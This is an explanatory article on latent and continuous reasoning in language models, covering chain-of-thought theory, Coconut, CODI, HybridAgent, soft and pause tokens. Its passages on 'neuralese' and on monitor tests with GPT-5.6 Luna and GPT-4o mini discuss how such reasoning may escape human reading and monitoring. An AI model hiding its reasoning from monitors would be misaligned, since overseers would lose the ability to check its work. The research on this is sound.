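# Latent and continuous reasoning in language models

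## What does it mean to reason without writing the reasoning down?

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a language model carries in its internal vectors rather than in written text. Most models that handle hard problems today write out their steps in ordinary language before answering, in text called a chain of thought (CoT). Researchers are increasingly trying to move some or all of those steps out of the text. One motive is speed, since the model must run in full for every word it writes. Another is that a vector can hold far more information than a word. The drawback is that people can no longer simply read the steps.

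### From one token to the next

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe a transformer's computation as a short algorithm. To process the word "bank" in "He drove to the bank", the model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, in a table. It then adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, and the sum is the first hidden state.

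The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares this position with itself and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the hidden state. A small feed-forward network processes the result and adds its own output. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. That token's embedding becomes the input to the next pass through the stack. "Latent" refers to the part of this process between the input embedding and the output layer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, define a model's latent space as the family of spaces that contain its hidden states,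 as opposed to the space of symbols used for its input and output.

Later positions can use the stored results of earlier ones through attention, so a pass does not start from nothing. But attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. AI 2027, a scenario of AI development published in April 2025, explains in a technical aside that only the chosen token carries information from late layers back to early ones.

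*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example of this problem. Fred takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered for a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. Earlier work cited in the paper traced such errors in another model, Gemma2-9B. In the shallow layers, the hidden state at "bank" mixed both meanings, and the river meaning became dominant only in the deep layers. The shallow layers of later tokens had no access to that result, so they relied on the usual association of banks with money. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but Mozer and colleagues argue that the limit is architectural.

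### Why writing steps down helps

CoT began as a prompting method. Users showed a model worked examples, or just added "let's think step by step", and accuracy rose. Li and colleagues point out that the examples helped even when they contained incorrect steps, which suggests that writing out the steps itself helps, apart from their content. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then trained models on annotated reasoning and later rewarded them for correct answers, which led the models to generate effective chains of their own.

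The usual explanation for why writing the reasoning down helps is that each pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many operations one after another. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post written at the research group Aether, counts 470 serial operations for the open model Qwen3-235B, five in each of its 94 layers. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and asks where each one ended up. Every shuffle acts on the arrangement that the previous one left. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle has to work out only one shuffle per pass, because the next pass takes the written arrangement as input and can use all its layers on the next shuffle.

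Li and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition. A transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a logic circuit of constant depth can handle however long the input. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, and its embedding size grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. The researchers also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which parallel computation handles well, needed little depth. The other three, composing permutations (the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit, are thought to be inherently serial, and models without CoT needed great depth or failed. With CoT, models succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

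The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer solve sequential problems it otherwise couldn't. For an input of a thousand tokens, those chains would have about ten steps and about a thousand steps. These theorems show what a model could compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Some of the theorems also rest on unproven, though widely believed, conjectures in complexity theory.

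### How much fits through a token

Writing solves the depth problem, but each token carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most log₂(150,000) bits, or about 17. The hidden state that produced it may hold 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as much. Zhu and colleagues give a similar comparison for a smaller vector, 15 bits against 40,960. Proponents of latent reasoning cite such figures to argue that a model loses most of each thought when it has to turn that thought into a token.

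*13 Arguments* raises the objection that converting vectors to tokens may not discard anything the model needs, because tokens may divide the vector space into just the bins that matter. Passing only tokens forward might even help, since early layers can specialise in basic processing if they do not have to handle everything the last layers produced. The post still describes it as odd that words, which grew out of human speech, would be the best medium for a machine that computes with vectors.

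In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much of a vector's capacity a model can use. They start from the nominal limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most d × b / log₂|V| tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|, or about 3,800 tokens for the figures above. They then froze a language model's weights and, for each text, adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 percent accuracy. Much of an ordinary text is predictable, so they also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. It removed about 4,900 bits, or 7 percent of the nominal capacity. With strings of random words, the longest text fell to 792 tokens, but the number of bits removed fell only to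 about 4,500, so bits are the better measure of what the vector holds.

Even those bits may be useless for further work. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, noticed that the 99 percent came from tests in which the model was given the correct preceding text at every step. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.1 percent that way but 0.4 percent when it had to continue from its own output, because the few errors were in the first two tokens and made everything after them go wrong. They fixed this by lengthening the text one token at a time and requiring the model to reproduce it perfectly at each stage, which worked for 1,438 tokens on average. Then they placed the finished vector before multiple-choice questions. Accuracy dropped moderately even though the original text was still there in plain words, and when the model had to generate its answers, it failed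 almost completely.

These vectors were used only to reproduce a text, and the models had not been trained to reason with them. A vector shaped by training on reasoning problems could behave quite differently. But the experiments do show that we can't infer from 65,536 bits of room that a vector allows thousands of times more reasoning.

### Where reasoning can sit outside text

A model can carry a vector forward along the sequence. It computes a final hidden state as usual, then uses that state as the next input instead of choosing a token. Zhu and colleagues write ordinary CoT as y′ = Decode(Transform(x, S)), where S is the stored context and decoding yields a token. Their latent version drops the decoding, so that z′ = Transform(z, S), and z can stay a vector for as many steps as the designers like. Coconut, a 2024 method from Meta, does this between the question and the answer.

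Alternatively, the model can run the same block of layers several times at one position before it produces a token. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call a model that does it a looped transformer. Looping increases the number of serial operations in each pass without adding parameters. Mozer and colleagues argue that it still does not let a model track a changing situation indefinitely. The model processes all positions in parallel, so a state that depends on the previous position's state has to be computed in a higher layer, and eventually no higher layers are left.

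*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes these designs along two axes. The vertical axis is how deeply a model can compute at one position, and the horizontal axis is whether the result carries over to the next position or has to be rebuilt there. Surveys use these terms somewhat differently. In *Reasoning Beyond Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count any sequence of latent thoughts before the answer as horizontal, including Coconut. Zhu and colleagues reserve "horizontal" for models that maintain a memory state over long sequences, and classify hidden-state feedback as "vertical".

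Transformers also need no special design to perform computation that they don't write down. When a model settles on the river meaning of "bank" in its middle layers, it makes a small inference that doesn't appear in its output. Every transformer does this kind of computation in every forward pass, up to the limit of its depth. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve this way, without written reasoning. The same computation happens for each token of a written chain of thought (CoT), so even a long and accurate CoT is an incomplete record of the model's computation.

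Even when a model writes its reasoning down, part of what determines the number of steps is in its hidden state rather than in the text. A hidden state is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and moving it along certain directions, called length directions, makes the written reasoning longer or shorter.

### Four ways to examine a hidden state

The example of Fred's bank illustrates the four methods that researchers use most in this field. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. A researcher could collect the hidden states at the word "bank" from a thousand sentences, label each one "river" or "money", and fit a linear classifier. If it sorts new sentences correctly, the hidden states contain the distinction, though the model may not use it.

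The *logit lens* applies a model's output layer early. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the output matrix to show which tokens score highest. At the word "bank", these might be "river" and "shore". *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses this kind of decoding on Huginn, a looped model, as it does arithmetic. For (3 + 4) × 2, one would track the ranks of "7" and "14" from one loop to the next. If "7" rose first and "14" overtook it later, that would look like a two-step calculation. A jumble of tokens is harder to interpret, since middle layers need not encode information in a form the output layer can decode.

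Neither method shows that a hidden state affects the answer. *Activation patching* tests this by replacing one hidden state with another. The researcher saves the hidden state at "bank" from the fishing story, then substitutes it at the same word while the model processes a story about a man who needs a loan. If the model now recommends boots, the answer depends on what that hidden state carries. Tarasov and colleagues used a related test that cuts connections instead of replacing hidden states. When they blocked attention to and from the crammed vector in the early layers, the model's lost abilities returned. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector drew the most attention, made little difference, so this conspicuous late-layer attention was a symptom of the damage rather than its cause.

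*Steering* adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states while it generates text. For example, subtracting the average "money" hidden state from the average "river" one gives a direction, and adding it might make a story about a bank more about water. If this works, it shows that the direction can change the model's behaviour, but does not show whether the model relies on that direction without steering.

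### The word "neuralese"

In public debate, people often call latent reasoning "neuralese", a word that comes from research on communication between artificial agents. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of agents that learned to cooperate by exchanging vectors, such as two cars approaching a crossing without being able to see each other. They called the agents' private code neuralese and tried to translate it by matching a vector with an English phrase when both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. UniReps' *Neural Babel* still uses the word for messages between networks.

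AI 2027 applied the term "neuralese" to a single model that passes vectors back to its own early layers, because people would probably struggle to interpret those vectors. Other writers use the term more loosely, and *reflections on neuralese* applies it to any reasoning in latent space. *13 Arguments* reserves it for long, opaque chains of recurrence, with more than 10,000 serial operations between one human-readable output and the next.

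The difference became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model would leave less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, said the technique was recurrent depth. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, called Astra a possible hybrid, with a neuralese loop inside a model that still needs written reasoning. OpenAI rejected the label, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *13 Arguments* puts current reasoning models at up to 500 serial operations per pass. Twice that depth would be about 1,000, a tenth of the strict threshold, though any use of a loop would count under the loose definition.

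## How is a model trained to think in continuous vectors?

During pretraining, a language model receives only token embeddings as input, so it gains little from a hidden state fed back in their place without further training. That training is hard to set up because nobody has a dataset of correct continuous thoughts. Most researchers have therefore started from written solutions and looked for ways to replace the text with vectors that serve the same function.

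### Coconut removes the written steps in stages

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. The model reads a question, and a marker after the question switches it into latent mode. In this mode, each last hidden state, called a continuous thought, becomes the next input in place of a token's embedding. After a set number of continuous thoughts, a closing marker returns the model to ordinary text, and it writes its answer.

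The swap works because hidden states and embeddings in these models have the same length, and the model's final normalisation step keeps the numbers from growing too large. Later positions can attend to a continuous thought just as they would to a token. Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when the model should stop thinking. This worked about as well as using a fixed number of thoughts, so they kept the fixed number.

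The researchers borrowed the training schedule from iCoT, an earlier method by Yuntian Deng and colleagues that deletes a model's written reasoning bit by bit until only the answer is left. Each training example has a question, a list of written steps and an answer. In the initial stage, the model learns ordinary chain of thought (CoT). In stage k, the researchers replace the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is the number of thoughts per step. They used two thoughts per step for arithmetic and one for logic.

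For example, in one of the paper's arithmetic problems, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs $100, and the question is how much he pays in a year.

| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model still has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
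| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| Final | 6 | answer 300 |

Because some problems, like this one, have more than three steps, the final stage removes any remaining text without adding more thoughts. The model then has to do the last multiplication within the six thoughts it already has.

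The training loss covers only the text that remains. Hao and colleagues mask the question and the continuous thoughts, so the model gets no direct score for what a thought contains. For a problem with m written steps, the loss in stage k is

Lₖ = −log p(sₖ₊₁, …, sₘ, a | q, z₁, …, zₙ)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, s is the written steps and z is the n continuous thoughts. The loss is low when the thoughts make the remaining steps and the answer easy to predict. Hao and colleagues point out that this does not require the thoughts to compress the deleted steps, although *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the training as compressing those steps into a latent state. In stage 1 of the lawn problem, the two thoughts need not encode "4 − 2 = 2", as long as they help the model produce "2 / 0.5 = 4". Training can improve the thoughts because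 every operation that produces them is differentiable, so the error on the later text is backpropagated through them to the model's weights.

### Why training has to run pass after pass

When a model trains on written reasoning, the whole text is available in advance, so the model can process every position of an example in a single pass and learn to predict all the next tokens at once. Continuous thoughts have to be computed one at a time, because each depends on the one before. Coconut therefore needs n + 1 passes for n thoughts, one to compute each thought and a last one to score the remaining text. For the lawn problem, that means seven passes in the last two stages. Storing earlier results avoids repeating work, but the passes still have to run one after another.

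*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) measured this training time on sequences of 128 tokens. With Coconut, the times for the forward pass and the backward pass (which computes the weight updates) both increased linearly with the number of latent steps. The paper's own method took nearly the same time regardless of the number of steps, because its training data specify each intermediate state, so the model can process them all in parallel.

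*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reduces sequential computation during training by using an approximation. It trains with a few passes, each of which processes all positions at once. In each pass, a position takes its recurrent input from the state that the previous pass computed for the preceding position. These inputs are slightly out of date, but the number of passes no longer grows with the number of thoughts.

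### Coconut's results on GPT-2

Hao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. They trained it separately for three tests. GSM8K covers school arithmetic, and its training set had about 386,000 synthetic problems with bare equations as the written steps. ProntoQA and ProsQA test logic with invented words, so that knowledge about the world doesn't help. In a ProntoQA problem, the model is given rules such as "every lorpus is floral" and must decide whether a statement about a character, such as Stella, is true. In ProsQA, which the team built for this paper, the model must decide which of two categories a character belongs to. The facts form a network with 23 nodes and 36 links on average, and many of the links don't help the model reach the answer.

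The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Each continuous thought counts as a token. Pause tokens are blank placeholders that give a model extra positions to compute in but pass no hidden state forward.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
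| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut without the staged curriculum | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Curriculum without continuous thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |

Written reasoning scored almost nine points higher on arithmetic, though it used three times as many tokens. On ProntoQA both methods were close to perfect, and Coconut needed about a tenth of the tokens. Coconut's clear advantage in accuracy was on ProsQA, where the model with written reasoning often invented links or followed a valid path to the wrong category. Hao and colleagues say Coconut did better there because a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, which lets the model search breadth-first.

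The bottom rows of the table weaken that explanation. A model that went through the same curriculum without continuous thoughts scored 95.5 percent on ProsQA and 99.9 percent on ProntoQA. Most of the gain over written reasoning on the logic tests therefore came from the training schedule. On arithmetic, however, the continuous thoughts added 12.5 points over the curriculum alone. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) retrained Coconut on GPT-2 and then removed its thoughts at test time. Accuracy barely changed on ProsQA but fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on GSM8K.

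GPT-2 did not learn to use its continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone. Without the staged curriculum, which starts from written reasoning steps, Coconut did slightly worse on arithmetic than a model that answered straight away.

On an Nvidia A100 chip, Coconut took an average of 0.09 seconds to solve an arithmetic problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning, and 0.11 seconds to solve a ProntoQA problem, compared with 0.85. Accuracy on GSM8K rose as the researchers increased the number of thoughts per step from zero to one to two, but dipped at three, when the loss spiked at the change of training stage and training became unstable.

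Hao and colleagues also tried two larger models with one thought per step. Llama 3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters, scored 26.0 percent when answering directly and 31.7 percent with Coconut. Llama 3-8B went from 42.2 to 43.6 percent. The gain on GPT-2 was 17.6 points, but with two thoughts per step and much longer training. They suggest that the move to latent reasoning is harder for larger models because these models have had so much training on language.

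### CODI learns from its own written reasoning

In Coconut's curriculum, a mistake at one stage can carry over into the next. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's weak arithmetic to this problem and replaces the stages with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour under easier conditions. The same weights serve as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer. The student sees only the question, produces six continuous thoughts by feeding back its last hidden state, and then answers. A small two-layer network adjusts each hidden state before it re-enters the model.

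Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD

L_teacher is the usual next-token loss on the written steps and the answer. L_student is the same loss on the answer alone, after the continuous thoughts. L_KD, the knowledge distillation loss, is the absolute difference between the hidden states in the teacher and student roles at the colon in "The answer is:", averaged over all layers. Earlier research had found that the hidden state at this position holds much of the information that determines the answer. Shen and colleagues block L_KD from changing the teacher's state, so it only moves the student's state towards the teacher's.

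In the lawn problem, the teacher would receive the first three equations followed by "The answer is:", while the student would receive six vectors and the same phrase. Shen and colleagues leave out the last equation, 100 × 3 = 300, because the teacher could copy the 300 from it. The teacher's hidden state at the colon would then contain little of the reasoning the student is meant to learn. When they left the last step in, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 31.7 percent. Without the alignment loss, it fell to 24.5 percent, not far above the 19.1 percent of a model trained only on answers.

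On GSM8K, CODI scored 43.7 percent with GPT-2, close to the 44.1 percent for written reasoning and well above Coconut's 34.1. With the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, CODI scored 55.6 percent, against 61.6 for written reasoning. Its six thoughts and two markers replaced about 25 tokens of equations, a compression of 3.1 times, and made answers about 2.7 times faster. Shen and colleagues then trained on fuller solutions with explanations in English, where eight positions replaced about 62 tokens, a compression of 7.8 times. With these solutions, CODI scored 35.3 percent on GPT-2, against 34.8 for written reasoning, and 49.7 percent on Llama, against 54.1.

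The CODI paper also tested GPT-2 and Llama on three sets of arithmetic problems that differed from the training data. On all three, GPT-2 did slightly better with CODI than with written reasoning, while Llama did worse with CODI. CODI's near-tie with written reasoning is therefore a result for GPT-2, a very small model.

CODI avoids the curriculum but still computes its thoughts one after another. On a single A100 chip, training took about 36 hours for GPT-2 and 48 for the Llama model. Shen and colleagues also note that the learning signal comes only at the end of the chain. It has to travel back through at least six steps to reach the first thought, which could become a serious problem if harder questions need longer chains.

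### What happens when the reasoning gets longer

The equations in these training sets are unusually regular. Yerram, He and Choi found in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) that more than half of the synthetic GSM8K problems reduce to just 100 structures, so a model can do well by learning the common patterns. When they held some structures out of training, CODI's accuracy on those structures was 27.1 percent for three-step problems and 13.8 percent for four-step problems.

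Yerram and colleagues compared CODI with their own method, C-MTP, which forms each latent vector by averaging the embeddings of two to four consecutive tokens from a written solution. Because the solution is already written, the averages can be computed in advance, and the model can process a whole example in one pass. They estimate that a C-MTP training step takes about half as long as a CODI step. On the held-out structures, C-MTP scored 42.9 and 24.0 percent.

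Both methods did poorly when the reasoning looked more like what a chatbot would write. The team had the models generate their own solutions to the arithmetic problems and trained on the correct ones. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.0 percent with written reasoning, 35.2 with C-MTP and 28.4 with ten CODI thoughts. When the team did the same with MATH, a set of harder high-school problems, the Llama model scored 23.8 percent with written reasoning and at most 9.9 with either latent method. A slightly larger Qwen model scored about 53 percent with written reasoning and at most about 14.5 with either latent method.

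CODI did worse with twenty thoughts than with ten on both sets of problems. C-MTP failed for a different reason. When it generated the vectors itself, one wrong digit or missing sign made everything after it wrong. But when it was given the averaged embeddings of a correct solution, it answered nearly as well as a model given the correct text, so the averaging loses little information.

These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned only from worked solutions. Today's strongest reasoning models are far larger and also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This is awkward to combine with continuous thoughts because the usual algorithms raise or lower the probabilities of the tokens a model sampled, and a continuous thought is the output of a fixed calculation, so it has no such probability.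 Yue et al. (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by mixing sampled tokens into the latent reasoning, which let them train without any written solutions. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning*, began with supervised training that replaced the most predictable written steps with embeddings, then applied reinforcement learning.

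### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) extended this two-stage recipe to models that use tools. A model has to write text to run a program or search the web, so the paper's HybridAgent does much of its thinking in vectors and switches to text for key decisions, tool calls and the final answer. The researchers built it on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the largest of which is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest GPT-2.

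HybridAgent doesn't feed the hidden state back unchanged. A small added network called HybridLink first turns it into something closer to a token embedding:

next input = h + W₂σ(W₁h)

Here h is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The model keeps the hidden state and learns only a correction to it. The correction matters a good deal at larger scale. Zou and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.2 percent on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, when trained with HybridLink, and 71.4 percent when trained with the unmodified hidden state, as in Coconut.

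The model enters latent mode by generating a marker as an ordinary token. It leaves when HybridLink's output is closer to the embedding of the closing marker than to that of any other token. Each latent stretch lasts between 16 and 256 steps. The model keeps its stored attention data between tool calls, so it can use its earlier latent reasoning without converting it to text.

The supervised stage, HybridSFT, uses 54,000 written solutions with tool calls. Other language models labelled each step as text or latent, and the researchers combined those labels with a measure of how predictable each step was to the model being trained. Predictable steps became latent, while tool calls and important decisions stayed in text. The model first learns where to place the markers. HybridLink then learns to output the embedding of the token that stood at each latent position in the written solution.

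Up to this point, the main model has been trained only on true token embeddings, but in use it will receive HybridLink's imperfect copies. The last part of HybridSFT prepares it for these in two passes. The first pass runs over the true text and collects HybridLink's predictions. The second substitutes those predictions for the true embeddings and trains the main model and HybridLink together. Two passes are enough for a latent stretch of any length, whereas Coconut needs more passes as the stretch grows. On MATH500, this step raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 73.8 to 84.2 percent, about the same as the 83.8 percent from ordinary training on text. A Coconut version of the same model reached 61.2 percent.

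The second stage, HybridRL, uses reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 search tasks. The model makes eight attempts at each question and receives a reward for correct answers, proper format and use of both tools. Zou and colleagues freeze HybridLink during this stage, so for a given set of weights, the text before a thought fully determines it. The probability of an attempt is then the product of the probabilities of its text tokens, so the standard algorithm works again. They record the thoughts from each attempt and replay them unchanged when they update the model. The reward does not favour latent mode, but the 14-billion-parameter model used it increasingly as training went on.

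The table compares HybridAgent's accuracy in percent with the best text-only model of the same size that went through comparable reinforcement learning.

| Test | 4B: hybrid / text | 8B: hybrid / text | 14B: hybrid / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5 / 36.3 | 43.3 / 41.5 | 45.8 / 43.3 |
| MATH500 | 82.2 / 81.8 | 84.6 / 82.8 | 88.2 / 87.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 40.9 / 38.4 | 48.0 / 46.5 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
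| WebWalker (finding facts on websites) | not tested | 42.5 / 32.0 | 49.5 / 40.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | not tested | 14.4 / 8.8 | 16.0 / 10.0 |

The leads in mathematics are all smaller than the average margin of error that Zou and colleagues give for those tests, about 3.8 points. The leads on the web tasks and the expert questions are well outside the margin. The 14-billion-parameter model also beat the much larger Kimi K3 on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, by 52.4 to 41.7 percent, but it scored only about half as high as Kimi K3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

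HybridAgent took 35.5 to 54.7 percent fewer steps than the matched text models, counting both text tokens and latent steps, and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times faster. Zou and colleagues estimate that the cost of a million questions falls from $470 to $176 for the largest model and from $359 to $98 for the smallest, excluding the cost of reading the prompt and running the tools. The step counts don't seem to explain the 73 percent drop for the smallest model, which took only about 35 percent fewer steps, because a latent step requires nearly as much computation as a written one. The step counts and cost estimates probably come from different questions.

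An observer can read a latent thought by looking up the token whose embedding is nearest to HybridLink's output. Doing this for every step produces a rough text. In one example about the physicist Wilhelm Wien, the readout turned Wien's displacement law into "William's distance law", but the reasoning was easy to follow. Zou and colleagues scored readability by how closely the vectors matched the direction of real token embeddings. They also checked whether the decoded words overlapped more with the question being answered than with other questions from the same test. Both scores improved with the two-pass training.

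The thoughts are readable because HybridLink learned to imitate the embeddings of written tokens, so they may hold little more than those tokens do. When the researchers replaced every thought with its nearest token embedding, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 dropped by only one point, to 87.2 percent. Using thoughts from a different problem cut the score to 48.6 percent, so the model does use their content. But if a single token can replace each vector, HybridAgent makes little use of the extra capacity that motivates latent reasoning, and its savings come mainly from taking fewer steps.

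Zou and colleagues also tested how well GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, could predict from the visible text alone whether the agent's answers to mathematics problems were right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.989 for the 14-billion-parameter HybridAgent and 0.990 for the text-only model, which showed nearly twice as much text. A capable monitor can often solve such problems itself, so they repeated the test with the weaker GPT-4o mini, which depends more on the visible reasoning. It scored 0.860 for HybridAgent and 0.818 for the text-only model.

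## What are soft thought tokens and thought markers?

Coconut and HybridAgent place special tokens at the start and end of a stretch of latent reasoning. Other methods insert tokens that only give the model more positions to compute in, or vectors that a second model has prepared for the question. Papers often give these tokens and vectors similar names, but they differ in what the model receives as input at each position.

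| Inserted item | Input vector | Depends on the question? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought marker | Learned embedding of a special token | No | Start or end latent mode |
| Pause or filler token | Embedding of a dummy token, such as a dot | No | Give the model more computation |
| Soft thought token | Vector computed for this question, often by another model | Yes | Supply content that helps the model reason |
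| Continuous thought | The model's own last hidden state | Yes | Carry reasoning to the next step |

If each cut in the lawn problem cost $90 instead of $100, the markers and dots would enter the model unchanged, while the soft thought tokens would be different vectors.

### How papers use "soft thought"

*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft thought tokens" for vectors that a small assistant model makes for a larger one. It also uses "Soft-CoT" for every method that reasons in continuous representations, including Coconut. *Soft Thinking* (2025) uses "concept tokens" for averages of word embeddings weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds random noise to these averages and calls the results "soft tokens", or "fuzzy tokens" when nearly all the weight in each average is on a single word.

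Later papers use these terms inconsistently. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) uses "soft tokens" for both the assistant's vectors and the averages. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) counts Coconut as a form of soft thinking, while *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) treats soft thinking as a separate class. Readers can usually tell which kind of token is meant by checking where the vector comes from, since a soft token is an average of word embeddings and a soft thought token need not be.

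### How a model enters and leaves latent mode

A thought marker is a token in the model's vocabulary with its own learned embedding. When a marker appears, the program running the model switches between text and latent mode. The model also receives the marker as input, so it can learn to compute differently before and after it.

To start a latent stretch, the program can insert an opening marker after the question, as Coconut does, or the model can generate the marker, as HybridAgent does. Ending the stretch is harder because a model in latent mode does not choose tokens, so it cannot generate a closing marker in the usual way.

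Most methods fix the number of steps in advance. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, used six thoughts for every test question because six gave the clearest results. According to *Thinking in Latents* (2026), a fixed number can be too many for easy problems and too few for hard ones. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model sometimes answers better from an intermediate step than after all the preset ones.

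A model can instead learn when to stop. Hao and colleagues tried a classifier for this, and *Learning When to Stop* (2025) uses supervised training and reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose how many steps to take.

Other methods decide when to stop with a hand-written rule, such as HybridAgent's check against the closing marker's embedding. Cold Stop, the rule in *Soft Thinking*, ends the reasoning once the model has been confident of its next token for several steps in a row. In every method, the decision can depend only on the question and the thoughts so far, so the model cannot check whether one more step would have improved the answer.

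### Pause tokens and filler dots

Written reasoning might help partly because it gives the model more positions to compute in, regardless of what the words mean. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's reasoning with a row of dots, and found no benefit. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reports in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* that producing unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before answering didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 either.

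Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, suspected that such models had never learned to use the extra positions. They pretrained models with 130 million and one billion parameters on text with a pause token scattered through it, then fine-tuned them on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer. The larger model beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks. Its exact-match score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, which asks for answers found in a passage, but its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. When they added pauses only during fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and less common, and arithmetic got worse.

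In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a task on which plain dots would make a clear difference. They chose 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three have digits that add up to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings, a model with 34 million parameters scored 100 percent with dots and 66 percent, close to guessing, without them. On a second task, counting matching pairs, accuracy was 93.6 percent with dots, 78.7 percent without them and 95.1 percent with written reasoning steps.

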